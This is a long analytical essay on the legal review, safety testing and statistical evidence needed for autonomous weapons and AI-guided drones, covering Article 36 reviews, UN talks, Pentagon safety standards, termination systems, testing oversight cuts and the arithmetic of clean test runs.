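An autonomous weapon that goes through both stages of senior review already gets a preliminary legal review and then a full one, both involving the Pentagon's General Counsel, its chief lawyer. The preliminary review is good at catching unlawful ideas while they are still easy to abandon. If a company proposes a drone that attacks anyone carrying a rifle, a lawyer can object before any tests that police officers, farmers and surrendering soldiers may also carry rifles.

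However, the preliminary review does little about later changes. The directive requires it only as part of the senior review, so lawyers may first see a semi-autonomous drone when it is nearly finished. The developer can still ask for an early opinion. This takes little effort, and it is useful to have a note from the lawyers on what evidence they will want before the test season starts.

Lawyers can also approve a weapon with conditions. Article 36 leaves room for this, since a state has to consider whether a weapon would be unlawful in only some circumstances. A reviewer might approve a drone for attacks on armoured vehicles in open country, in daylight, within a marked area of ten square kilometres and for no more than thirty minutes. The approval could also require each new software version to pass a fixed set of tests, including a maximum error rate on civilian vehicles. Engineers could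 then retrain the software as often as they liked, and would need to return to the lawyers only if a version failed the tests or they wanted to go beyond the conditions.

This approach seems to suit fail-fast development best because the lawyer approves a range of behaviour instead of one version. A unit's own legal adviser could also check a field modification against a written list of conditions in an hour, but could not repeat the whole review in that time.

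Conditions are only useful if they hold in combat. Software can enforce a time limit or a boundary on a map, but it can't easily enforce a rule against using the drone near civilians. That rule depends on an operator, who may not know who is in the next valley. A reviewer should be suspicious of any condition that an operator under fire couldn't check. Conditions would also mean little if the weapon could change its own behaviour during a mission. The UN draft of December 2025 addressed this with a call for states to ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its mission parameters, including through "real-time machine learning", without human intervention.

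### Advisers inside the companies

Wood and Hamilton propose that the United States and other NATO countries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to give advice when the companies want it. Review would then happen during development instead of at the end. They don't think cutting rules can replace this, partly because many rules that look unnecessary were written in response to accidents, some of them fatal.

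Under this scheme, a lawyer might notice in the second week that a company's test set has no pictures of ambulances, which the engineers could fix in an afternoon. If the lawyer noticed a year later, the company might have to repeat its trials. Operational advisers could similarly tell engineers that soldiers will ignore a warning light while wearing night-vision goggles. Wood and Hamilton expect the same advice to help with the senior review and testing, because all three checks use much of the same evidence.

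The scheme would save only limited time because it doesn't shorten the tests. Good early advice should mean that fewer versions fail at the end, but if measuring a new model's behavior takes six weeks of flights, the advice won't reduce that. The advice is also voluntary, so a company in a hurry could ignore its adviser, though a careful one would probably use the advice a lot. The Pentagon might partly correct this by letting contracting officers give credit to bidders who bring in advisers early.

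A more serious worry is that the adviser may lose independence. An adviser who spends a year with a team will come to like some of its members and want the drone to succeed. If a problem appears late, the adviser may be reluctant to admit having missed it. Some advisers may hope for a job at the company. If the same person then carried out the formal legal review, they would be judging their own work.

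Wood and Hamilton describe the advisers as supporting companies without adding oversight. This partly answers the worry, because someone who only gives advice can't trade away an approval. But the adviser also can't stop anything, and one who is friendly to the company could still affect the outcome by shaping the evidence that reaches the reviewer. Armed forces have long faced a similar problem, since military lawyers work beside the commanders they advise, but those lawyers remain members of a legal service with its own superiors and careers.

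The scheme would be safer if it copied that arrangement. The government would employ the advisers, and a lawyer who had never worked with the company would carry out the formal review. Directive 3000.09 already sets a similar standard for the working group that supports the senior review, where only government employees and active-duty service members may serve. The adviser's written advice would go into the file, including any advice the company rejected. Companies may dislike this, and some would ask fewer questions, but without the record a reviewer can't tell whether the adviser improved the weapon or only made the paperwork look better.

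### A price on delay

A memo dated 5 November 2026 puts the opposite pressure on reviewers. Vincent reported that Hegseth used it to tell senior officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". They must report each case to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

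There is a fair argument for this. Drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and an official who blocks a request for defences seldom has to explain the harm that results. A written record would make that harm visible. But Vincent's report on the order mentions no matching record for approvals that turn out badly, such as approval of a jammer that disrupts a civilian aircraft. If a lawyer holds up a request to ask for missing test data, the officials who made the request may have to log the delay as a risk, even if the data later justify the wait.

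Under the memo, military departments and agencies must also now send completed legal reviews to the Office of the General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser. An earlier version named a deputy general counsel for the unmanned-systems portfolio, who would also have helped to coordinate a "fielding review". The corrected copy removed both references, and the Pentagon did not immediately explain why. The new route shouldn't change the reviews' conclusions, since they are complete before they reach the task force. But they will pass through the organisation responsible for getting counter-drone weapons to the troops before they reach the department's chief lawyer.

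Counter-drone weapons are an easier legal case than most because they attack machines. At bases inside the United States, the harder questions concern aviation and communications law, which is one reason the domestic part of a legal review matters. Applying the same accounting to drones that attack vehicles or people would be riskier, because lawyers would be under pressure to answer the hardest questions in the least time.

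### Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia have joined Additional Protocol I and are among the few countries that have published accounts of how they review weapons. In Britain, lawyers from the three armed services carry out the reviews. They also consider how the law is likely to develop, because a weapon may stay in service for thirty years. They work at the defence ministry's doctrine centre, outside the organisation that buys the equipment, and this separation is worth copying wherever a government puts advisers inside companies.

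Australia explained its review process to the UN experts in 2018. In a 2019 paper, it presented legal review as one of a series of controls that runs from design, through testing, training and the rules for each operation, to an evaluation after the weapon's use. This approach suits a changing weapon better than a single certificate, because lessons from an operation can feed into the next review. However, neither country has published enough of its reviews for outsiders to judge how well its lawyers handle weekly software updates.

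### What the UN talks settled

Since 2017, a group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also restricts mines and blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a text. Under its December 2025 draft, countries "should" review these weapons before deployment, and should also review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, objected in March that weapons reviews are already a legal obligation under Article 36, and wanted the draft's recommendations to become binding rules.

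When the experts met again in September, the chair had changed "should" to "must" and tied the duty to each state's own legal obligations. Delegates agreed on little in the 3 September debate, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. The United States wanted to drop the word "must" and could not accept the clause on modifications. Russia called that clause redundant and wanted to delete it. Turkey, which hasn't joined the protocol, objected to wording taken from Article 36. Peru and Brazil defended the paragraph, which Brazil's delegate called "absolutely central".

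The United States probably objected to the phrasing of the international text and not to legal reviews of modified weapons, since the Pentagon's own directive already requires such reviews and the United States had earlier offered alternative wording. Britain's delegate pointed out that the clause called for a review of whether the modification complied with the law, when the question was how the modification affected the system's ability to be used lawfully. A lawyer who examines only the update can easily approve it, because adding a few thousand training pictures doesn't break any law by itself.

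The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Beforehand, Turkey put on record that each state would conduct the reviews in the report "in accordance with its own obligations", according to the United Nations transcript of that day. So whatever the final wording on modifications, Turkey does not regard the report as creating a new duty to review. Other changes weakened the text for legal reviewers, who need evidence that a weapon is predictable and reliable. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a press report, based on anonymous sources, that in the final 15 hours American and Russian diplomats removed wording that required forces to operate these weapons in a "predictable and reliable" way. Human Rights Watch nonetheless called the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations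 Growing* (2026).

The report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon could widen the scope of legal reviews. It depends on what a system is "capable of" doing, whereas the Pentagon's directive also considers how forces intend to use it. A drone that can choose its own targets, but which troops use only with an operator selecting them, could therefore be semi-autonomous under the directive and autonomous under the report. The description also covers a combination of weapons and other components "operating together". Aurel Sari warns in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, that this could bring sensors and data-processing software under Article 36 merely because they might feed information to an autonomous weapon. A company that updates only the image-analysis software in such a network could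 then be changing a weapon in the legal sense.

The convention's review conference reached no conclusion specifically about legal reviews. It ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Instead, the experts have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as quoted in Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold, who supports a treaty, says this process gives either country a veto over binding rules.

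States will not decide whether the instrument will be binding until the drafting ends. Until then, Article 36 still applies to countries that have joined the protocol, and American developers have to satisfy the Pentagon's directives. The experts can return to modified weapons in 2027, but the two countries that objected to the September clause can still block any new clause.

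## Planning tests so that failures do no harm

Lawyers and senior officials judge an autonomous weapon largely by its test record, and when a team fails fast, much of that record will be crashes and wrong choices. Those failures are acceptable only if nobody is in the area where the drone could come down. Keeping people out of that area takes planning before the first flight, and the Pentagon has a standard method for it.

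### Rating one hazard

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) sets out the method, which a company must follow when its contract requires it. The team lists the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident, and rates each one by how bad the accident would be and how likely it is. It then reduces the risk, checks that the reduction worked, and asks an official to accept the remaining risk. Designing the hazard out is the preferred way to reduce risk. Warnings and training come last, because they depend on people remembering them under stress.

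The list has to cover more than the drone. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), slides from a Pentagon technical information centre, includes operators, friendly forces, noncombatants, the command post and the enemy in its analysis of a small launched drone.

The 2012 edition is still in use, with one amendment from September 2023. The amendment defined civilian harm and requires programmes to include any requirements for reducing it in their specifications (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). A working group has also been preparing a larger revision, 882F, and by 2024 had found 62 gaps in the current text, according to slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association. The Department of the Air Force's safety supplement *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, dated 1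 May 2026, still cites 882E.

Suppose that a drone built to hunt vehicles sometimes dives on a person instead, and that trials and simulations suggest this happens once in every 500 attacks. Somebody could die, so the hazard is "catastrophic", the worst of the four severity categories. An attack drone flies into its target only once, so its working life is a single attack. The standard's example figures give these results for any hazard that could kill.

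| Chance of the accident in one drone's life | Level | Risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | Frequent | High | The service's acquisition chief |
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | Probable | High | The service's acquisition chief |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Occasional | High | The service's acquisition chief |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | Remote | Serious | The executive above the programme manager |
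| Less than 1 in a million | Improbable | Medium | The programme manager |
| Impossible | Eliminated | None | Nobody needs to |

At one in 500, the risk is high. If engineers add a heat sensor that rejects anything smaller than a car and the rate falls to one in 5,000, the risk drops from high to serious, and a less senior official can accept it. At both levels, a representative of the future users must also agree.

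The bands are crude, though. "Remote" covers a thousandfold range, so engineers could make the drone a hundred times safer without changing its rating. Rating a single drone also does not account for the size of the fleet. If all of the 200,000 drones that the Pentagon plans to buy chose their own targets and one in 5,000 went wrong, they would dive on about 40 people. The standard describes each probability level for a whole inventory as well as for one item, and an official deciding whether to accept the risk should ask for both ratings.

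The standard allows teams to assess "event risk", the risk from a hazard during one event, such as a test, with a specified version of the hardware and software. If range staff have cleared everyone from the area the drone could reach, it can't hit a person on that flight, whatever its software does. The team could even fly a model that makes the error once in 20 attacks and learn a lot from the flight.

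Strictly speaking, a new software version needs a new event rating. The team can confirm the old rating in minutes if it depended on an empty range and a reliable way of stopping the drone, but they have to start again if it depended on the model working correctly.

### How strictly to check the software

New software has no established failure rate, so the standard adds a second software rating, which combines severity with the amount of control the software has. The strictest control category, "autonomous", is for software that could cause an accident before anything else could detect the problem and intervene. The directive uses the word differently, so a drone that is semi-autonomous under the directive may have "autonomous" guidance software under the standard if it dives out of radio contact.

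In the example, the recognition software chooses the target and starts the dive, with nothing to stop it. Since a death is possible, the software falls into the first of five levels of criticality. The team must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If any of this is unfinished, they must report the software's contribution to the danger as high.

Safety engineers learn as little as weapons lawyers do from analysing a learned model's code. A better design limits the model to proposing a target, which a small separate program or an operator must confirm before the fuze can arm. The team can then argue that the model belongs in a lower control category and at the second level, which doesn't require code analysis. The strictest checks move to the small program, which an engineer can read in full in an afternoon.

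### From simulation to soldiers

Teams usually expose people to a weapon in stages. In the second stage below, called hardware in the loop, engineers connect the drone's real computer and sensors to a simulator that feeds them an artificial flight.

| Stage | What the team can learn | Who could be hurt | What must hold before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software flies and chooses in thousands of invented situations | Nobody | The team has a safeguard for every hazard on its list, and the software has stayed within its limits |
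| Hardware in the loop | Whether the real computer, sensors and radio react in time | Laboratory staff, from motors and batteries | The safeguards work when engineers cut the link or inject faults |
| Range flights without a warhead | Navigation, resistance to jamming, recognition of real targets and decoys | Range crew, and people outside if the drone escapes | Every termination command has worked, the drone has stayed inside the boundary, and engineers can explain each wrong target |
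| Live warheads on a closed range | Whether the fuze and warhead work with everything else | Crews who handle explosives or clear duds | The fuze has never armed early, and a safety board is satisfied |
| Trials with troops | Whether tired soldiers understand and control the weapon | The soldiers | Operators can stop an attack without an engineer's help |

A good simulation score is the weakest of these results, because the simulator contains only what its developers thought to include. An Air Force official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called it critical to fly AI pilots after training them in simulation, to check how far the real aircraft differs from the simulated one. Engineers can use each unexpected result on the range to correct the simulator. If range flights never lead them to change it, they probably aren't examining the results closely enough.

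A drone can still be dangerous with its warhead removed. A ten-kilogram drone diving at 40 metres a second carries about 8,000 joules, more than twice the energy of a full-power rifle bullet. Testers therefore need to keep people away from unarmed flights too, and use mannequins or heated dummies to test how the software responds to a person.

Tests with live warheads also fall under older rules. The Pentagon's fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features to prevent a fuze from arming by accident, and two different physical conditions must release them. The shock of launch might release one and sustained airspeed the other. A software command alone shouldn't arm the warhead. A team that replaces the fuze with a home-made one to save a month loses a protection that doesn't depend on its AI.

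Soldiers should test a weapon only once they can handle its remaining faults. Before soldiers operate a system in a test, the Army requires a written safety release that lists the system's known hazards and the limits on its use. If a company sends the test unit a new version of a drone every week, someone has to check every week that the release still describes it accurately.

A team can still move quickly through these stages. It might retrain a model overnight, run it through simulation and the laboratory rig in the morning, and fly it unarmed in the afternoon. It can save live firings for the versions that seem promising enough. Engineers must also repeat some earlier tests after each change, in case it has broken something that used to work.

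### Keeping a failure inside the range

On a crewed test aircraft, a safety pilot can switch off the software and take the controls. This works for flying errors, which a trained pilot notices quickly. Someone watching a small drone on a screen has much less information and may have two seconds to react, so a remote safety pilot gives far less protection.

Engineers can also fit a monitor, a simple independent program that can override the learned controller. Many times a second, it uses the aircraft's position, height and speed to check whether the aircraft is about to cross a fixed limit. If so, it disconnects the learned controller and hands over to an ordinary autopilot, which might level off or fly home. The monitor needs its own sensors, because if both programs rely on the same satellite signal and an enemy fakes it, the monitor won't detect that the aircraft is off course.

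A monitor can enforce only rules that engineers can state simply. It can keep the drone below 300 metres or stop the warhead from arming outside a marked square. It can't reliably tell a person from a vehicle, because that would take another learned model, which would make its own mistakes. In the example, a monitor can therefore limit where the drone might choose the wrong target, but it can't prevent that choice within those limits.

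Geographic limits work the same way, using a boundary stored in the drone. Testers should set it well inside the real edge of the range, because a drone that stops its motor still travels some distance as it glides or falls.

The last safeguard is a termination system, which ends the flight by cutting the motor, forcing a dive or breaking up the aircraft. At 40 metres a second, a drone travels 200 metres in the five seconds a range officer might need to notice a problem and press the button. If the button doesn't work and the drone has half an hour of battery left, it could end up 72 kilometres away. A working termination system can therefore reduce the area that range staff must clear from the size of a large county to that of a few fields.

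The termination system has to work when everything else has failed, so it needs its own radio receiver, power supply and means of stopping the aircraft. If termination is just a command to the main computer, which is a tempting design on a cheap drone, it won't work when that computer has frozen.

Jamming tests are hard to make safe because the jammer may also block the termination signal. Testers can have the drone end its flight whenever it loses that signal, but if the jammer blocks every signal, the drone will come down before they can see how it behaves alone, which is often the purpose of the test. To observe that behavior safely, they need a termination channel that the jammer leaves clear, or a timer and flight boundary that work without any link.

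### An AI fighter pilot with a way out

The X-62A, an F-16 fighter that engineers modified to imitate other aircraft, shows how much software a team can change between flights if the containment is good. In early December 2022, teams working for the US defence research agency DARPA loaded AI pilots into it and flew it several times over a few days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Less than three years earlier, the programme had been running simulated dogfights.

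By September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 test flights, and the teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of almost 5,000 per flight. Edwards Air Force Base and DefenseScoop give the same figures, but DefenseScoop took them from a Pentagon update, so both rely on the programme's own count. Lines of code are a poor measure of danger, since one wrong line can crash an aircraft and thousands of others may do nothing important.

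That same September, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, the first such dogfight within visual range. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, flew in the X-62A.

Software changes on this scale could add months to a conventional flight programme, because engineers would have to show that each new version was safe to fly. The X-62A has a "safety trip" system that takes control away from experimental software. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it let the team fly new AI pilots within hours of an update, with no airworthiness problems. The trip system stayed the same when the AI changed, so the safety case did not depend on how well the AI performed.

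But the X-62A teams tested flying, whereas the main worry with an autonomous weapon is what it attacks. No one aboard was going to fire a real missile at the other aircraft. The X-62A is also one expensive aircraft with trained pilots and a large staff. A start-up with a hundred plastic drones can copy the principle more easily than the equipment.

Later tests moved closer to weapons work. In one series, DefenseScoop reported, the X-62A used live infrared sensor data to make 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. The Air Force has also begun live firings from its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters. Anduril's version had its live-fire test in July 2026. General Atomics' version then fired an air-to-air missile in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert, and a validation event was due in December, according to DefenseScoop's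 *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). These aircraft carry no safety pilot, so the empty airspace and the equipment have to do more to contain a failure.

### Failures to welcome and failures that stop the flying

Prototype drones are built to reveal failures such as running out of battery early, drifting off course inside the boundary, losing a wing or failing to detect a tank. The team should log each failure, fix it and fly again the same day if it can.

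Some failures should ground every copy of the drone until engineers have found the cause and shown that the fix works. These include a failed termination command, a drone leaving its boundary, a fuze arming early and an attack outside the weapon's approved limits. Even if nobody is hurt, each means the team has lost part of the protection that made frequent failure acceptable. An unexplained dive on a mannequin is useful evidence in early unarmed flights, but it should also ground the drones if the next stage involves live warheads or troops.

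The same fault can fall on either side. A navigation error of 200 metres is routine in the middle of the range and serious near its edge, so managers should judge a failure by whether the safeguards held. Several habits suggest that a programme is getting this wrong:

- It publishes a single success rate in which a flat battery and an escape from the range count the same. Anduril's "tiny fraction" defence of its test record has this problem.
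- Engineers widen a limit after the drone crosses it and then record the flight as a success.
- Flights that the range officer ended early go into the log as "no test", without a reason.
- The manager who answers for the delivery date also decides when flying resumes after a termination failure.
- Nobody has deliberately triggered the termination system since the last hardware change.

Programmes can also make the opposite mistake of formally investigating every crash of a cheap drone, which soon teaches staff to fly less or report less. Hegseth's instruction to account for small drones as consumables is sensible, as long as everyone understands that only the drones are expendable.

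### Who judges the tests

The developer judges most tests because it runs most of them and knows the software best, but it also wants to sell the weapon. Each military service has its own testers, including a separate operational test organisation for trials under realistic conditions. These testers don't work for the company, but they belong to the service that wants the weapon.

Weapon safety boards have a narrower job, which is to examine whether a weapon could hurt the people who store, carry or launch it. A board can therefore be satisfied with a drone that reliably attacks the wrong vehicle, as long as it doesn't explode prematurely. The Navy created its board, the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, after a fire on the carrier USS Forrestal in 1967 killed 134 sailors. The Air Force has a board for non-nuclear munitions and the Army has one for fuzes.

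The operational test office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), is outside the military services. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. For major programmes, the law requires operational testing and a report from the director before full-rate production. The law also bars the manufacturer's employees from helping to run those tests, except in jobs they would do in combat. This is an obstacle for a company whose engineers work beside soldiers and fix things on the spot, because they can do that in earlier trials but not in operational tests.

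### Cuts to the independent testers

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). He allowed only one senior executive among the civilians and ordered contractor support to end within seven days. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. But anonymous sources tied the cut partly to the office's plan to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile shield, according to Albon's *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025).

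Accounts differ on how large the office had been. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that it had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. A defence official told DefenseScoop that there were 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 civilians in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so the office has recovered some of its staff.

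The number of programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Based on GAO's count of posts, the office had about three programmes for each civilian before the cut and nearly four in January 2026, even though it oversaw fewer. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contract supporting that access stopped.

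Two of the losses bear directly on autonomous weapons. The office now has gaps in its knowledge of electronic warfare, including jamming, and it closed its directorate for emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a quick route that skips many of the usual steps. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid realistic testing. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it identified no case where this had happened.

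In a letter of 12 August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They put the reductions at about 74 per cent of staff and almost 80 per cent of the budget, and complained that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify them. They also cited an earlier GAO finding that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely failed to bring testers in early. Hegseth was therefore right that the testing system needed changing, but involving testers early takes more of their time, and the cuts leave fewer testers to do the work.

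In the summer of 2026 the office took its annual reports off its public website. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", as quoted by POGO, which has put copies online. An official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is reasonable for future reports, but removing reports that had been public for years does little to address it. The law still requires an unclassified report to Congress. Smaller developers also lose a way to learn how other companies' weapons failed.

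Since 23 March 2026 the office has again had a permanent director, Amy Henninger, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. By May it had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing, and in June it was still analysing how many staff its workload needs. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI was short of staff too, with three of its ten posts filled in February, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions, GAO finds*.

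A Senate bill would make the commander of a proposed robotics command the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. That commander would understand drones better than most testers and could run trials quickly, but would also be judging weapons that the command exists to promote.

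## How many tests are enough, and what a software update does to the evidence

Whoever judges a weapon's tests has to decide how good a record is good enough. Suppose a drone that chooses its own targets flies 300 practice attacks without a warhead and never dives on the wrong thing. A drone that attacks the wrong thing once in 100 attacks on average could still have that record. And if engineers then retrain the software, some of those flights are no longer evidence of how the weapon that troops receive will behave.

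### What a clean run supports

Let p be the chance that the drone attacks something it shouldn't in any one trial. The chance of a clean trial is then 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in any other, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n.

A safe weapon will usually produce a clean run, and a fairly dangerous one sometimes will. So the tester asks how high p could be before a clean run of that length became a real surprise. By convention, a surprise is something with a chance below 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate:

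p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than a few dozen trials this is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Wrong attacks this allows in 1,000 attacks | In 200,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 | 19,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 2,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 1 | 200 |
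| About 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.1 | 20 |

The last column shows what the figures would be if all 200,000 small drones that the Pentagon plans to buy chose their own targets, which they won't. The figures are upper bounds, so the true number of wrong attacks could be far lower, but the tests alone can't show that it is.

To show from trial counts alone that a fleet will probably make less than one mistake, a developer needs about three error-free trials for every drone in it. A fleet of 200,000 drones would need 600,000 trials, and nobody will fly that many. Officials then have to accept a weaker claim, limit where the drones go, keep a human operator involved in the decision, or find other kinds of evidence.

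One wrong attack doesn't disqualify a drone, but it increases the number of trials needed. The upper limit on the failure rate becomes about 4.7/n, so supporting a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trials, compared with 2,995 if there are no wrong attacks. The Pentagon's safety standard uses 1 in 1,000 as the line between high and serious risk for a hazard that could kill. At ten minutes a flight, with one drone in the air at a time, 2,995 flights take about twelve working weeks. A company that updates its model every two weeks would go through six retraining cycles in that time.

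Other industries have faced this problem. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing cannot show that software meets the failure rates expected of systems that keep an airliner flying. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, published by the research organisation RAND. To show that its cars kill no more often than American drivers do, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

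Weapons developers have an easier task in one respect. People also attack the wrong targets with weapons they aim themselves, so nobody expects an error rate as low as one in a billion. With enough effort, a test programme could demonstrate a rate of 1 in 1,000. But developers have to choose the figure before test flights begin, because the directive doesn't set one.

### Trying until it passes

Fail-fast development repeats tests many times, which can mislead even an honest team. Suppose a drone's true rate of wrong attacks is 0.5 per cent and the team wants 300 clean trials in a row. After each wrong attack, the engineers change something and restart the count. Suppose also that none of their changes has any effect.

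At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, a run of 300 attacks has a 22 per cent chance of being clean (0.995^300). Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one clean run is 92 per cent (1 − 0.78^10). The team needs about 700 flights on average to get one. It will then believe that its last change fixed the fault, and the report on the final version will correctly record 300 attacks and no errors.

The official claim of a rate below 1 per cent happens to be correct here. But if the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of getting at least one clean run would be 5 per cent with one attempt and 40 per cent with ten, so after repeated attempts the stated 95 per cent confidence would no longer mean much.

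Adding up all the flights is not a complete answer, because some changes do work, and the old failures then no longer describe the current weapon. Engineers get better evidence by reproducing a failure, and if they can't, they don't know whether they have fixed anything. If the drone dived on a tractor with the sun low behind it, the team can fly that scene 50 times with the old software and 50 times with the new. If the old version goes wrong 20 times and the new one never does, luck is not a plausible explanation.

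A reviewer should therefore ask for a log of every run, including abandoned ones, and for the pass rules that the team wrote before testing. The rules can allow for repeated attempts. If a team declares that it may try up to ten times, requiring about 530 trials without a failure in each attempt, instead of 300, keeps the overall chance of wrongly concluding that the failure rate is below 1 per cent at 5 per cent.

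The team can also use a sequential test, which lets it stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the method in 1943 for American wartime weapons testing. Suppose the team wants to tell a drone that fails once in 1,000 attacks from one that fails once in 100, with about a 5 per cent chance of error either way. It would accept the drone after about 325 flights without a failure, add about 255 flights for each failure, and reject the drone if a second failure came within the first 180 or so. A failure doesn't restart the count, because the rule already takes failures into account. A real change to the software does, because the test covers only one version.

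Image tests need the same discipline as flight tests, because a model can do well on a set of images because engineers tuned it on them, even if nobody meant to cheat. For operational tests, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and is never seen by developers. The set must include unfamiliar and misleading inputs and grow over time. The programme appoints a "trusted agent" to help look after the test data, and the testers withhold the independent set from developers.

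Even a secret test set becomes less reliable with reuse. Each time a company learns whether it passed, it learns a little about the set, and after thirty weekly releases it may have fitted its model to the test by trial and error. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) shows how to slow this down by limiting and blurring the feedback the analyst gets. Testers can report only a pass or a fail and replace part of the set regularly. The manual excludes reinforcement learning until test methods for it mature. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error, and engineers often use it to train AI pilots. Developers of such software can still keep the test data separate by giving it to colleagues who don't train the model.

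### When 300 flights are not 300 trials

All this arithmetic assumes independent trials that resemble real use. Drone tests tend to break both assumptions.

A team might fly its 300 attacks at ten sites, thirty at each, past the same few decoys in similar weather. If the drone copes with a site once, it will probably cope again, so the later flights add little evidence. The usual correction divides the number of flights by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of flights per site and r measures how strongly results at one site agree. With thirty flights per site and an r of 0.2, the 300 flights provide about as much evidence as 44 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to between 6 and 7 per cent. The team can't estimate r from a clean record, because all the results are the same. It has to assume a value or, better, fly at more sites.

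A flight also counts only if the drone had a chance to make the mistake in question. If 40 of the 300 flights passed a bus, the team has 40 trials for attacks on buses, which supports a limit of about 7 per cent. Test ranges contain very few buses, so I expect most large flight totals to shrink when counted this way.

An enemy will deliberately break the assumptions behind the tests. A drone might go wrong once in 10,000 attacks under ordinary conditions, but once in 20 when somebody hangs a particular pattern of netting over a lorry. If the enemy discovers the pattern and uses it everywhere, the second rate is what matters. No number of flights in ordinary conditions would reveal the second rate, so the team needs people who try to fool the drone, and it should report their results separately from the average.

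### What simulation and earlier versions can add

Simulators can run cases that can't be run on test ranges. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes simulations that run faster than real time and cover trillions of scenarios. It also says that methods covering many situations rely on simplifying assumptions, while the most accurate tests are slow, expensive and few. It advises testers to combine several kinds of evidence into one argument that the system is safe and effective.

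Simulation can't replace live flights. Trillions of simulated flights can precisely estimate the rate of wrong attacks that the simulator predicts, but only live flights can limit the rate of those it misses. If 300 live flights match the simulator's predictions, the simulator could still be missing a fault that occurs once in 100 attacks. To claim a lower rate, the team needs another reason to trust the simulator, such as well-understood physics. That reason often exists for flight dynamics, but not for how a muddy fire engine looks through a cheap camera.

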